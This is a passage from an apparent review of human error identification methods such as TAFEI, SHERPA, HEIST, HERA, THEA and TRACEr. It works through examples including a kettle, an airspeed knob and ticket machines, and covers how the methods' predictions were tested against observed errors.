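Which moves are possible depends only on the device. The analyst counts a move as possible even if no one would want to make it, and Baber and Stanton cite Murphy's law as their reason. A possible move is called illegal if it doesn't serve the user's goal, whether or not it breaks a rule. For example, asking a cash machine for a balance is illegal if the user came for cash but legal if they came for the balance.

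### The kettle

Salmon and colleagues work through a manually operated electric kettle. The HTA has five tasks: fill the kettle, switch it on, check the water, switch it off and pour. The kettle has seven states, which gives this matrix:

| From / to | Empty | Filled | On | Heating | Boiling | Off | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | L, task 1 | I, error A | – | – | – | I, error B |
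| Filled | | – | L, task 2 | – | – | – | I, error C |
| On | | | – | L, machine | – | – | I, error D |
| Heating | | | | | L, machine | – | I, error E |
| Boiling | | | | | I, error F | L, task 4 | I, error G |
| Off | | | | | | | L, task 5 |
| Pouring | | | | | | | |

The kettle makes the moves marked "machine" by itself. Task 3 appears nowhere, because looking at the water does not change the state of the kettle. These are the seven errors:

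| Error | Description | Suggested design change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Switch on an empty kettle | Transparent walls, or a link to the water supply |
| B | Pour from an empty kettle | Transparent walls, or a link to the water supply |
| C | Pour cold water | Constant hot water, or heating that starts when the user puts the filled kettle on its base |
| D | Pour just after switching on | Display showing the water temperature |
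| E | Pour while the water is heating | Display showing the water temperature |
| F | Leave the kettle boiling | Automatic cut-off |
| G | Pour boiling water before switching off | Automatic cut-off |

Error F is a move from boiling to boiling. The user does nothing, and on a kettle with no cut-off that is a mistake.

The aim is to replace each I with a dash. An automatic cut-off does this for F, since a kettle that switches itself off cannot go on boiling. The cell next to it changes from "L, task 4" to "L, machine", because the user no longer has to do that task. Error G can then occur only in the moment before the switch trips.

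Some of the other remedies achieve less. A link to the water supply would make it impossible to switch on an empty kettle, but transparent walls only make the emptiness easier to notice, and someone who isn't looking will switch it on anyway. A temperature display leaves D and E as possible as they were before. Salmon and colleagues offer all these changes as illustrations, without having assessed their cost or feasibility. Still, the matrix provides a test that SHERPA's remedy column lacks: the analyst can fill in the cell again for the new design and see whether the letter has changed. (In the server migration described earlier, withholding permission to delete until the record counts match would turn an illegal transition into an impossible one.)

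The matrix has no letter for switching the kettle off before it boils, which someone in a hurry might do. "Off" in this analysis means the water has boiled and is ready to pour, so switching off early returns the kettle to "filled", and the published matrix leaves the backward moves blank. An analyst who wants to find such errors has to fill in all 49 cells.

On some devices, hardly any transition is impossible. Baber and Stanton analyse a digital watch with four buttons, three of which change function from one state to the next, and the goal of changing the date to 1 March. Their matrix has 16 cells, of which 5 are legal, 11 are illegal and none is impossible, because the user can press any button at any time. They applied the label "illegal" loosely. Their own diagram shows no button that leads straight from the time display to setting the date, so by the rule that cell should contain a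 dash, for impossible. The number of illegal transitions depends on how strictly the analyst applies the rule, so comparing two products by their totals is risky.

### The video recorder again

Salmon and colleagues also reproduce a TAFEI analysis of the video recorder, based on the same HTA as the SHERPA table. The matrix has 13 illegal transitions, which reduce to six basic types of error. SHERPA's 21 errors reduce to six types as well, but they are not the same six:

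| Type of error | SHERPA | TAFEI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming with no cassette in the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Not selecting the programme number | Yes | Yes |
| Not waiting when the machine needs time | Yes | Yes |
| Not entering the programming details | Yes | Yes |
| Not checking the clock | Yes | No |
| Not pressing the confirmatory buttons | Yes | No |
| Switching the machine off by accident | No | Yes |
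| Inserting a cassette while the machine is off | No | Yes |

TAFEI misses the clock error because checking the clock doesn't change the device's state, which is also why task 3 is absent from the kettle matrix. SHERPA misses the accidental switch-off because the analyst goes through the steps of the HTA one at a time, and none of them involves switching off. It is harder to explain why TAFEI misses the confirmatory buttons. Pressing them does change the recorder's state, so by the reasoning behind error F in the kettle, a user who fails to press one has made an illegal move from a state to itself.

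The two methods also differ within one of the shared rows. SHERPA's error is failing to enter the details *correctly*, which includes typing 8.00 instead of 9.00. In the TAFEI diagram, a recorder with the wrong start time is in the same state as one with the right time, so the matrix has no cell for the mistake. The analyst could split the state in two, but would have to think of the error first. Salmon and colleagues suggest that using both methods may be better than using either alone, and the video recorder example supports this.

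### Why TAFEI finds fewer errors

*Validating TAFEI* (Stanton and Baber, 2005) calls SHERPA a divergent method and TAFEI a convergent one. SHERPA attaches up to ten error modes to each action, and novices tend to accept too many of them to be safe. TAFEI limits the analyst to moves between known states and uses the HTA to identify those that lead away from the goal. In trials with novices, SHERPA produced about ten times as many false alarms as TAFEI.

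SHERPA and TAFEI differ in the kind of question the analyst has to answer, more than in the number of questions. For the video-recorder task, SHERPA would involve 170 questions if all 17 steps were actions, while the TAFEI matrix has eleven states and so 121 cells. An analyst using SHERPA must judge whether each error is credible, and a cautious person can nearly always answer yes. TAFEI instead requires the analyst to determine whether the machine permits a move, which can be settled by trying it or asking the designer. However, the TAFEI matrix has no cell for a missed check or a wrong start time, even when the error is credible.

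### Large devices

Barry Kirwan objected in 1998 that TAFEI takes a lot of effort, and that the diagrams and the matrix soon become unwieldy even for moderately complex systems. The matrix does grow quickly, because the number of cells is the square of the number of states. A device with 50 states needs 2,500 cells. The number of states can also grow much faster than the number of parts. For example, ten independent on/off switches have 1,024 possible combinations.

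The developers reply that an analyst should start from one goal and map only the states on the way to it and those the user might stray into, rather than the whole device. If that is still too many, the analyst can nest the diagrams, with a coarse one for the whole task and a finer one inside each of its states. The transition matrices for five diagrams of ten states each have 500 cells in total, compared with 2,500 for a single diagram of 50 states.

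This works for kettles and ticket machines. In a trial on a car radio-cassette player, people learned TAFEI in about three hours and applied it in another three, slightly longer than SHERPA took. But nesting saves work by leaving out the moves between one small diagram and another, and in a large plant some of the dangerous errors may be among those moves. Stanton and Baber acknowledge that nearly all the applications so far involve one person using one device, in separate steps, with a clear boundary between the two. They cite an analysis of high-voltage switchgear in electricity substations as a first step towards larger systems. The diagrams can also be hard to get. Researchers who considered using TAFEI to predict pilots' errors found that no state-space diagrams existed for Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

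### Rewritable routines

The matrix shows that an error is possible but not why anyone would make it. Stanton and Baber developed a theory of "rewritable routines" to explain this. A user looks at what the device displays, compares the available moves with the goal, and picks the one that seems relevant. The routine for that choice stays in working memory for only a couple of seconds, and the next state overwrites it. An interruption can therefore erase the routine, and two options that both look relevant can compete.

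Users also bring habits from other machines. People buying tickets from machines on the London Underground often put their money in first, as they would at a chocolate machine. The designers expected them to choose a ticket first, as they would at a ticket office, and the machines had labels telling people not to insert money first. Baber and a colleague studied the machines with TAFEI and field observation, and proposed a design with fewer options at each state and a clearer order. This led to a touch-screen machine that London Underground introduced across the network.

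Baber and Stanton concede that many manufacturers prefer the opposite approach and let users do nearly anything at any time, presumably so that nobody gets stuck. Baber and Stanton would rather guide the user, but a device can block illegal moves only if it can identify the user's goal.

Little evidence supports the theory. In one study, Baber and Stanton gave nine people blank outlines of CD players and asked where they expected to find ten controls. At least seven agreed on where the volume control would be in every layout. This supports the idea that people bring habits to a new product, but the study did not test whether each state overwrites the last routine.

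The theory is also meant to cover mistakes, which the first version of TAFEI handled less well than slips. Baber and Stanton imagine a guest in a holiday home who loads a dishwasher after a heavy dinner and presses "Wash". Every move is legal, but the machine is set for lightly soiled glasses, so the plates come out dirty. The guest may have assumed the last user's setting was a default, or may have been afraid to touch the controls. These are good guesses that a designer could act on, but they come from the analyst's imagination rather than the matrix.

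### States of the task

TAFEI describes the device as a set of states and the user's actions as steps. Matthew Bolton's *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (2017) describes the user's task in states too, treating every activity and action in a task model as ready, executing or done. The model specifies what must be true before an activity can start, repeat or finish, much like an HTA plan written in logic that a computer can evaluate. Other conditions follow from an activity's place in the hierarchy, such as the previous step being done.

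An error is a change of state that happens when the conditions forbid it, or fails to happen when they require it. Bolton's main example is a coffee machine that takes pods:

- An intrusion is doing something at the wrong time, such as going to collect the coffee while the machine is still brewing.
- An omission is leaving something undone, such as walking off with the full mug while the power is on and the used pod is still inside.
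- A restart is beginning an activity again partway through, such as pouring in more water when there is already enough.
- A delay is failing to move on, such as pausing after lifting the handle.

Two other kinds of error concern the content of an action. A substitution is entering the wrong value or acting on the wrong target. This would include the wrong start time that TAFEI missed. A misremembrance is storing the wrong thing in memory.

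Bolton derives the detailed types by asking which conditions the person violated. This gives 52 types, more than twice as many as SHERPA has error modes, but the model generates them, so nobody has to remember the list. The scheme also recovers part of what SHERPA lost when it dropped the psychological mechanism. An analyst using SHERPA would code both the forgotten pod and a half-filled reservoir as something left undone or incomplete. In Bolton's scheme, the two errors call for different remedies because the user forgets the pod when the goal, a mug of coffee, is already achieved, but underfills the reservoir by not attending to the water level.

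The taxonomy covers all of Reason's slips and every entry in Erik Hollnagel's influential 1993 list of the outward forms of error. It does not explain why the person's attention failed. It also leaves out mistakes by people who do not know how to do the task, since they have no correct version of it in mind to depart from.

### Checking every combination

Because the conditions are exact, a computer can generate the errors and work out where they lead. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser do this with model checking, a technique that engineers use mostly on computer hardware and software, in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (2019). The analyst supplies the task model, a model of the device, and a statement that must always hold. For a pump that delivers pain medication, the statement might be that the patient never receives more than the prescribed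 dose. Software adds the possible errors to the task and searches every state that the person and the device can reach together. If the statement fails in any state, the analyst gets the exact sequence of events that led there. If the search finds no failure, this proves that none exists in the model.

SHERPA's table has a row for each error and TAFEI's matrix has a cell for each move, so both deal with errors one at a time. Checking combinations by hand is impractical, since the 21 errors in the video-recorder table form 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. If the device model included the alarm, a model checker would find the combination missing from Embrey's chlorine-tanker table, a wrong weight followed by a failure to monitor the filling. It would also show whether an illegal transition ends in harm or only delays the user by a few seconds, a difference that TAFEI's matrix does not record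 because it marks both with an I.

Bolton and colleagues tried the method on a pain pump, a radiation therapy machine and the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter. Two older methods of generating errors, one based on the observable forms errors take and the other on lapses of attention, had each found failures in the pump or the radiation machine that the other could not reproduce. The new method accounted for both sets. It also found both known and previously unknown failures in the helicopter procedures.

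Kirwan's objection applies even more strongly here. The number of states grows exponentially as the analyst adds parts that operate at the same time, and a large model can exhaust the computer's memory or take too long to search. The proof also applies only to what the analyst put into the models. If someone had modelled the control room at Three Mile Island before 1979, the result would have depended on whether they thought to include a water gauge that could mislead the crew.

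A model checker also treats a one-in-a-million sequence and a daily one alike, since both are possible. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, combined the search with human reliability analysis, the field that THERP began, so analysts can compute how likely each outcome is. Bolton, Son and colleagues later studied how skills people learned on an old version of a task can cause errors after a company changes it.

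## HEIST, HERA and other question-based methods, 1994 to 2001

SHERPA and TAFEI work best on tasks an observer could watch, and less well when the operator has to interpret something, such as the alarms at Runcorn. Barry Kirwan, a specialist in human reliability, designed the Human Error Identification in Systems Tool (HEIST) to cover this kind of mental work as well. He published it in 1994 in *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment*.

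Kirwan writes there that early analysts thought it was fairly easy to predict what an operator might do wrong, and that only predicting how often was hard. They built data banks of human failure rates, but nobody was using them by the time he wrote. Unlike a valve, which has very few functions, a person can interpret the same reading in several ways, depending on their goal.

### Eight kinds of behaviour

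HEIST has eight tables of questions, one for each of eight kinds of behaviour that Kirwan based on Rasmussen's work. The analyst takes a task step from the HTA, assigns it to one or more of these kinds, and asks every question in each matching table. The invented examples below follow an operator who hears a high-level alarm on a storage tank.

| Kind of behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Activation/detection | Notice the alarm |
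| Observation/data collection | Read the level and flow gauges |
| Identification of system state | Conclude that the tank is overfilling and the sensor is working |
| Interpretation | Work out that the tank will overflow in ten minutes |
| Evaluation | Compare stopping the pump with diverting the flow |
| Goal selection/task definition | Decide that preventing a spill matters more than finishing the transfer |
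| Procedure selection | Choose the emergency shutdown procedure |
| Procedure execution | Press the stop button and close the valve |

SHERPA covers the last row in detail, and its retrieval errors cover reading the gauges. Its selection errors touch on the choice of procedure. But none of its 24 modes describes the error of an operator who reads the gauges correctly and wrongly attributes the readings to a faulty sensor.

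Shorrock and Kirwan (2002), in *Development and application of a human error identification tool*, group HEIST's eight kinds of behaviour by broader mental function. They place detection and observation under perception, procedure execution under action, and the other five under judgement, planning and decision-making. They place none under memory, although HEIST does include forgetting as a cause of errors in other kinds of behaviour.

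Each question concerns one of six performance shaping factors: time (T), interface (I), training and experience (E), procedures (P), task organisation (O) or task complexity (C). The code PET1 therefore marks the first question about time in the table for procedure execution. Salmon and colleagues reproduce four rows of that table, slightly shortened here:

| Code | Question | Error mode | Possible causes | Remedies |
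|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET1 | Could the operator fail to carry out the act in time? | Action omitted | Too little time, poor sense of time, poor crew coordination, manual variability, topographic misorientation | Training, team training, emergency procedures, ergonomic equipment |
| PET2 | Could the operator carry out the task too early? | Action too early | Poor sense of time, poor crew coordination | Training, supervision, perceptual cues, displays that show the time |
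| PEP1 | Could the operator carry out the task inadequately? | Wrong action, omission or error of quality | Manual variability, random fluctuation, misprompting, misperception, memory failure | Training, ergonomic equipment and procedures, accurate and timely feedback, supervision |
| PEP2 | Could the operator lose their place, or forget an item? | Omission or error of quality | Memory failure, interruption, vigilance failure, missing cue | Procedures with built-in checks, error-tolerant design, good feedback, supervision |

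"Manual variability" means that a hand never makes exactly the same movement twice. "Topographic misorientation" means that a person goes to the wrong place, such as the wrong part of a panel.

An analyst using SHERPA starts with an error mode and has to imagine how it could come about. HEIST starts with a question and lists the error mode, causes and remedies in the same row. It gives the analyst no firmer basis than SHERPA for judging whether an error is credible. It is hard to think of a task step that an operator could not "carry out inadequately", so a cautious analyst will answer yes to PEP1 nearly every time.

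### The airspeed knob

Salmon and colleagues illustrate HEIST with an Airbus A320 landing at New Orleans on its autoland system. To slow the aircraft, the pilot turns a knob until the speed display reads 190 knots. The analyst classifies this step as procedure execution and finds two errors, using further questions from the same table:

| Code | Error mode | Error | Possible causes | Consequence | Remedies |
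|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3 | Action on wrong object | Pilot turns another knob, such as the heading knob | Topographic misorientation, mistaking alternatives, similarity matching | Speed stays the same and the aircraft turns to the heading entered | Ergonomic design of controls and displays, training, clear labelling |
| PEP4 | Wrong action | Pilot enters the wrong speed | Similarity matching, recognition failure, stereotype takeover, misperception, intrusion | Aircraft flies at the wrong speed | Training, procedures with checks, prompt feedback |

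The number 190 is both a sensible speed in knots and a valid compass heading in degrees, so the autopilot would accept it. In SHERPA the error would be A6, "right operation on wrong object". HEIST adds reasons why a trained pilot might make this error, and the remedy depends on the reason. The designer could move the knobs further apart if the pilot reaches for the wrong place or, if the knobs feel alike, change the shape of one, as Chapanis proposed for the landing-gear switch.

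But HEIST lists three causes for this error without helping the analyst choose among them, and "ergonomic design of controls" covers the remedies for all three. Salmon and colleagues complain that such remedies are too generic to be useful, and this one doesn't tell a designer how to make the controls ergonomic.

The same review also analyses this landing with Human Error HAZOP, which applies HAZOP-style guidewords to the steps of an HTA. Like the HEIST analysis, it predicts that the pilot will use the heading knob. Its remedies are more specific than HEIST's, including an audible overspeed warning, and it gives a recovery step, the point at which the pilot next has to set the speed. The HEIST example has no recovery column, although Salmon and colleagues say the analyst should note recovery. The HEIST example also doesn't rate probability or criticality, so the table doesn't show which error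 to deal with first.

The example also leaves out most of what HEIST adds to SHERPA. Turning a knob is procedure execution, so the analyst opens only one of the eight tables. The pilot must have understood where the aircraft was in its approach and decided to slow down, but the HTA has no step for either. HEIST can prompt questions about thinking only if the HTA includes a step that involves it. For example, an analyst may open all eight tables for a step written as "respond to the alarm", but will probably open only the last, procedure execution, for "press the stop button".

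### What HEIST costs

In trials on predicting pilots' errors, people took an average of 110 minutes to apply HEIST and 62 minutes to apply the Human Error Template (HET), a checklist of twelve error modes for flight decks. Training took about 90 minutes for either method, so the extra time comes from working through HEIST's questions, many of which Salmon and colleagues found repetitive. HEIST also gave the least accurate predictions of the four methods in a test on the New Orleans landing.

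Kirwan suggested that a single analyst could use HEIST without being an expert on the system. Salmon and colleagues think the analyst needs to be a professional in human factors or psychology, which is plausible because HEIST uses terms such as "stereotype takeover".

Shorrock and Kirwan are kinder to it. They rated HEIST above SHERPA for comprehensiveness and for the usefulness of its remedies, and level with it for time. Kirwan was rating his own method, however, and he and Shorrock entered "not known" for its predictive accuracy and for how far different analysts agree when they use it. Salmon and colleagues found no evidence in the literature that anyone had used HEIST in practice. (The US Federal Railroad Administration's Human Error Investigation Software Tool has the same initials but is unrelated.)

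### HERA

In 1998 Kirwan reviewed 38 techniques and judged only nine both publicly available and practically useful. THERP and SHERPA were among the nine, but HEIST and TAFEI were not. Because no single technique met all of an analyst's needs, he proposed a toolkit, Human Error and Recovery Assessment (HERA), for Britain's nuclear power and reprocessing industry.

A HERA team first decides how much analysis the plant deserves. A new and hazardous plant whose operators have critical roles needs the whole procedure, while an older one with a clean record and minor roles for its operators can have a reduced version. The team then describes the scenario, including the time, staff and equipment available, and draws up an HTA. Nine overlapping modules follow:

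1. Mission analysis covers the ways in which the task as a whole could fail.
2. Operations-level analysis identifies the mode of failure.
3. Goals analysis has twelve questions about the goals in the HTA.
4. Plans analysis has twelve questions about the HTA plans.
5. Error analysis is a step-by-step search, with error modes from SHERPA and THERP.
6. A further set of questions deals with performance shaping factors, namely HEIST's six and stress.
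7. Fourteen questions deal with psychological error mechanisms.
8. HEIST serves as a back-up check and a source of remedies.
9. Human Error HAZOP is a final check.

HERA's fifth module includes "action repeated", an error mode that SHERPA lacks. Reason's example of the person returning from a phone call shows how easily someone can do a step twice. HERA also includes "action in the wrong sequence" and "rule violation".

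Mission analysis has five questions, such as whether the operators could run out of time or carry out the wrong task. The team continues the analysis if the answer to any of them is yes, so the questions will rarely rule anything out. In Kirwan's hypothetical example, the operators of a nuclear power station have to restore power and cooling. If they take too long, the reactor core degrades, and the recovery entry is "grid re-connection". In SHERPA a recovery is a later task step, but here it may come from outside the control room.

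#### Goal errors and plan errors

HERA's third and fourth modules cover planning in more detail than any of the other methods do. They list seven goal errors and ten plan errors. Kirwan's labels are brief, so the table adds invented examples in which a hotel's night staff respond to a fire alarm.

| Goal or plan error | Example |
|---|---|
| **Goal errors** | |
| No goal | The staff argue about whether the alarm is real |
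| Wrong goal | They try to silence the alarm instead of protecting the guests |
| Outside procedures | The fire is in the building next door, which the hotel's instructions do not cover |
| Goal conflict | One person wants to fight the fire and another wants everyone to leave |
| Goal delayed | They decide to evacuate after ten minutes of looking for smoke |
| Too many goals | They try to wake the guests, fight the fire and save the computers all at once |
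| Goal inadequate | They set out to clear one floor when the whole building is in danger |
| **Plan errors** | |
| No plan | They decide to evacuate but not how |
| Wrong plan | They send the guests down in the lifts |
| Incomplete plan | They plan for the bedrooms and forget the basement gym |
| Plan communication failure | Nobody tells the porter which floors to clear |
| Plan co-ordination failure | Two people clear the second floor and nobody clears the third |
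| Plan initiation failure | Everyone agrees on the plan and waits for someone else to start |
| Plan execution failure | The porter knocks on only half the doors |
| Plan sequence error | They begin with the floor furthest from the fire |
| Inadequate plan | Two people try to wake sixty rooms by knocking, which takes too long |
| Plan termination failure | They go on searching after every guest is safely outside |

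The 1994 guidelines had two codes for plan errors, and one of them, "incorrect plan executed", had to cover most of the errors in this table. HERA separates a plan that would never have worked from one with a gap in it and one that is too slow. It also covers errors that arise between people, such as when a crew has a sound plan but one member has never heard it. One prompt is whether the operators could have no goal because of a flood of conflicting information, an unanticipated situation or a disagreement. "Outside procedures" fits the operators at Three Mile Island.

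The categories overlap. Someone could reasonably call the lifts an inadequate plan, or the forgotten gym a wrong plan. As with SHERPA's classification of task steps, the overlap matters little if the team records the problem somewhere.

The plan errors can also reveal a missing step, which SHERPA's step-level modes cannot. "Operation omitted" means leaving out a step that is in the HTA, and a step that was never in the HTA has no row in the table. In the AI-generated plan to move customer records to a new server, if a customer changes address after the agent has copied that record, the new database will hold the old address. The two record counts will still match, and the agent will delete the only copy of the new address. Every step has gone as written, but the plan is incomplete because it has no step to stop changes during the copy or to carry them across. HERA's label would not identify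 that gap by itself, but it would lead a reviewer to ask what the plan leaves out.

HERA assumes that the analyst knows what a good goal or plan would be. In a nuclear power station, an analyst can compare what the operators might do with what the designers and the emergency procedures require. A reviewer without such a standard can still find some errors by asking whether two goals conflict or whether everyone knows the plan, but cannot recognise that a goal is wrong without knowing the right one.

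#### Whether anyone used HERA

In his 1994 book, Kirwan defends elaborate methods, arguing that complex systems often need "correspondingly complex assessment procedures". Salmon and colleagues doubt that the extra work produces anything. They expect a HERA team to find the same errors repeatedly in different modules, and see no reason why HERA would do better than SHERPA or HET, which are far quicker. Getting operators, designers, engineers and human factors specialists into the same room would also be difficult.

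Nobody had tested either view by 2003, when Salmon and colleagues wrote that HERA had yet to be applied to a real system. It is unclear whether anyone has applied it since. A report that someone has "used HERA" may not refer to the toolkit, because two other projects have the same acronym. The *Human Error in ATM Technique (HERA-JANUS)* belongs to a European project on errors in air traffic management, on which Kirwan also worked, and the *Human Event Repository and Analysis (HERA)* belongs to the NRC.

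Shorrock and Kirwan admit that error identification techniques in general have been used in practice much less than the effort of developing them would suggest. HERA was an extreme case of this.

### THEA

A group at the University of York developed the Technique for Human Error Assessment (THEA) for engineers who are still deciding what a system should do. Fields, Harrison and Wright assume in *THEA* that these engineers know their field but have no background in psychology. THEA's questions follow Donald Norman's model of action, in which a person forms a goal, plans, acts, then perceives and interprets the result to see whether the goal has been met.

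Before asking any questions, the engineers describe a concrete scenario, including the people involved, the surroundings, the equipment and how events might go differently. Fields and colleagues describe a new flight deck for two pilots, in which computers replace the flight engineer. The designers chose an emergency in which the engineer would have been especially important, because they knew least about how the new crew would cope in that situation. Deliberately looking for situations that strain the design partly answers the objection that an analyst misses whatever the writer of the task description did not foresee. But Fields and colleagues rely on expert judgement to decide when there are enough scenarios.

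In the example that Salmon and colleagues reproduce, a user wants to record a television programme on three consecutive Mondays. The analysts ask twenty questions about entering the date, and most raise no problem. One that does is whether the user can satisfy the goal without achieving all its sub-goals. The analysts answer no, and warn that the user may overlook the sub-goal of setting the daily/weekly option. After entering the date, the user can press the right-hand arrow and move on to the hour without setting this option, which is then no longer available. The analysts propose an interlock to stop users bypassing the option.

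In SHERPA this would be another "operation omitted". THEA's question leads the analyst to the reason, which is that the recorder lets the user move on as if the date were complete. Salmon and colleagues consider the lack of a list of error modes a drawback, since analysts may not know what kinds of error to look for. They also found the questions hard for people outside human factors to understand. In the published example, the analysts entered "None" for exceptional circumstances, so the template does not guarantee that analysts will think of any.

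### TRACEr

Steven Shorrock and Kirwan developed the Technique for the Retrospective and Predictive Analysis of Cognitive Errors (TRACEr) for air traffic control. Salmon and colleagues say it came from the European HERA project, but Shorrock and Kirwan trace it to a British feasibility study and say that later projects in Europe and the United States built on it.

Three of TRACEr's eight sets of categories describe how an error came about, each in more depth than the one before. Suppose a controller does not respond to a warning on the screen. The outward error mode is an omission. At the next level, the controller may not have seen the warning, or may have seen it and decided not to act. At the deepest level, a controller who missed it may have been staring at another part of the display, and one who ignored it may have assumed it was a false alarm. A louder warning might help the controller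 who missed it, but would do little for one who no longer believes the warnings. An analyst who lacks evidence about the causes can stop at the outward error mode.

Unlike HEIST and HERA, TRACEr had already been used in practice when its developers described it in full. Over five years, several specialists had applied it to incident reports, simulations and new equipment. One project considered whether controllers could safely reduce the gap between aircraft in unregulated British airspace from 5,000 to 3,000 feet vertically and from five to three nautical miles horizontally. The team used TRACEr to analyse 31 past incidents, to classify errors in simulations and to predict new ones. Shorrock and Kirwan argue that using one tool for both past and future errors keeps the predictions based on what controllers actually do. Users in an early trial complained of the time and expertise it required.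 Salmon and colleagues found no study of how accurate its predictions were.

TRACEr also separates the detection of an error from its correction. The analyst asks how the controller became aware of the error and through what medium (such as the radio or the radar display), then what the controller did to correct it and how. At each stage, the analyst also asks what helped or hindered and whether the aircraft were still a safe distance apart.

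SHERPA combines detection and correction in one recovery column. In the video-recorder table, the entry for the backwards cassette is "Immediate". TRACEr separates them, so detection would be immediate but correction might come too late. However, Shorrock and Kirwan use the detailed questions only for errors that have already happened. When analysts use TRACEr to predict errors, they record only the recovery steps, much as in SHERPA.

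## Predictions tested against observed errors, 1987 to 2009

An analyst's list of predicted errors is of little use unless people make some of them. The obvious way to check is to watch people do the task, but researchers have seldom done so. Salmon and colleagues call this lack of testing the main problem with error identification techniques, and attribute it to the cost, the time and the difficulty of getting access to working systems.

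Early comparisons relied on ratings rather than observed errors. In 1992 Barry Kirwan compared six techniques for comprehensiveness, accuracy, consistency, theoretical validity, usefulness and acceptability. SHERPA ranked highest overall, and he recommended combining it with expert judgement. His 1998 review, which led him to propose HERA, judged techniques against fourteen criteria. Stanton and Baber distrust this kind of evidence because the samples were very small, a technique can look sensible without predicting anything, and analysts may prefer a technique because they know it.

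In 1987, Murgatroyd and Tait compared predictions with real errors in an equipment calibration task. Embrey's technique predicted 98% of the errors with serious consequences that people made over five years. None of the later tests described here covers as long a period of real work. But the 98% figure leaves out predicted errors that never happened. An analyst who ticked every error mode at every task step would have scored 100%, and the resulting table would have been too long to use.

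### The sensitivity index

To take account of wrong predictions as well, Stanton and Stevenage proposed a formal scoring method in 1998. They took it from signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell a signal from noise. Every error that could conceivably happen goes into one of four groups:

- A hit is an error that the analyst predicted and people made.
- A miss is an error that people made but the analyst did not predict.
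- A false alarm is an error that the analyst predicted but nobody made.
- A correct rejection is an error that the analyst left out and nobody made.

The sensitivity index is the average of two shares, the share of real errors that the analyst predicted and the share of non-errors that the analyst left out:

Sensitivity index = ½ × [hits ÷ (hits + misses) + correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + false alarms)]

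In an invented example, people make nine kinds of error with a machine, and an analyst predicts 20, of which seven are right. The number of correct rejections depends on how many errors the researcher thinks were possible, so the table gives two scores for the same predictions, each based on a different total.

| | 90 possible errors | 45 possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7 | 7 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
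| False alarms | 13 | 13 |
| Correct rejections | 68 | 23 |
| Share of real errors predicted | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |
| Share of non-errors left out | 68 ÷ 81 = 0.84 | 23 ÷ 36 = 0.64 |
| Sensitivity index | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 7 ÷ 20 = 35% | 7 ÷ 20 = 35% |

The analyst's predictions are the same in both columns, and 13 of the 20 are wrong. The index rises from 0.71 to 0.81 only because the researcher added 45 possible errors that nobody predicted or made.

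Nobody can observe the maximum, so the researcher has to choose it. For TAFEI, Stanton and Baber use the number of cells in the transition matrix. For SHERPA, a researcher might multiply the number of task steps by the number of error modes, but splitting the task into more steps would then raise the maximum. If the maximum in the example grew without limit, the index would approach 0.89 and the 13 false alarms would have almost no effect on it. Two scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same maximum.

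The scale from 0 to 1 is also misleading, because a score near 0.5 shows no skill. An analyst who predicts nothing scores 0 on the first share and 1 on the second, which averages 0.5, and an analyst who predicts everything gets the same average. A score of 0.7 is therefore less than halfway from no skill to perfect.

### Ticket machines and chocolate machines

Baber and Stanton's 1996 study of London Underground ticket machines compared predictions with more than 300 purchases, which an observer recorded in several periods totalling 24 hours. Buying a ticket had 15 associated types of error. SHERPA predicted 12 of them, nine of which occurred, while TAFEI predicted ten, all of which occurred. Salmon and colleagues give validity scores of 0.8 for SHERPA and 0.9 for TAFEI. The scores are high but come from only two analysts, both experts in the technique.

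Stanton and his colleagues then tested beginners' predictions for a simpler machine. Students had to predict the errors people would make when using a 50p coin to buy a Lion Bar, a 24p chocolate bar, from a vending machine. Observers had watched 75 purchases without the buyers' knowledge and recorded nine types of error, such as pressing the wrong number or leaving the change behind.

Each of the three groups had 36 students. All of them had a lecture and a video on human error, including Reason's distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes. One group then wrote down the errors it expected. The other two had another hour of training, one in SHERPA and the other in TAFEI, and practised on a kettle.

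| Average per student | Own judgement | TAFEI, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of nine | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Misses | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| False alarms | 1.8 | 1.5 |

TAFEI users found about half as many errors again as students relying on their own judgement, without raising more false alarms. SHERPA users found more than either group but also raised many more false alarms. (*Validating TAFEI* puts the hit rates at 25% and 39%, because its text mentions eleven observed error types. Its tables count nine, which makes the rates 31% and 48%.)

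The comparison favours the structured methods, though part of their advantage may have come from the materials. Students using SHERPA or TAFEI received a finished HTA of the purchase, and those using TAFEI also received a diagram of the machine's states. The students relying on their own judgement received neither and had an hour less training. A list of the steps might have helped them as much as the structured methods helped the others. The TAFEI group also didn't have to draw the diagram, which is the hardest part of the method.

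#### Practice with the answers

The TAFEI students repeated the exercise twice, at one-week intervals. Their hits rose from 4.3 to 5.4 on the second attempt and stayed at that level on the third, while false alarms rose gradually from 1.5 to 2.2. The sensitivity index rose from 0.73 to 0.78 and then to 0.79.

Stanton and Baber interpreted the improvement as learning, but the students had seen the record of observed errors after each attempt and the machine was the same every time, so some of the improvement could be memory. More surprisingly, the students still missed an average of 3.6 of the nine errors after seeing the observed errors twice.

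At the first attempt, 29 of the 36 students predicted that buyers would forget their change. Only one predicted that buyers would push the flap too early, but by the third attempt 14 did. The number predicting that a buyer would put in coins and walk away also rose, from 11 to 19, although no buyer in the record had done this.

#### Equal scores for unequal lists

In the 1998 study, part of the same programme of experiments, 25 novices using SHERPA reached an index of 0.74, almost the same as TAFEI's 0.73 at the first attempt. They raised an average of 15.4 false alarms, against 1.5 with TAFEI. Stanton and Baber give these as false-alarm rates of about 20% and 3%.

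By the formula, an index of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 20% imply that the SHERPA novices found about six of the nine errors. Roughly six of their 21 or 22 predictions were therefore right, or a little under 30%. With TAFEI, 4.3 of 5.8 predictions were right, or about 74%. The SHERPA list covers more of the real errors, but a designer would have to do far more sorting to use it, a difference the index barely reflects.

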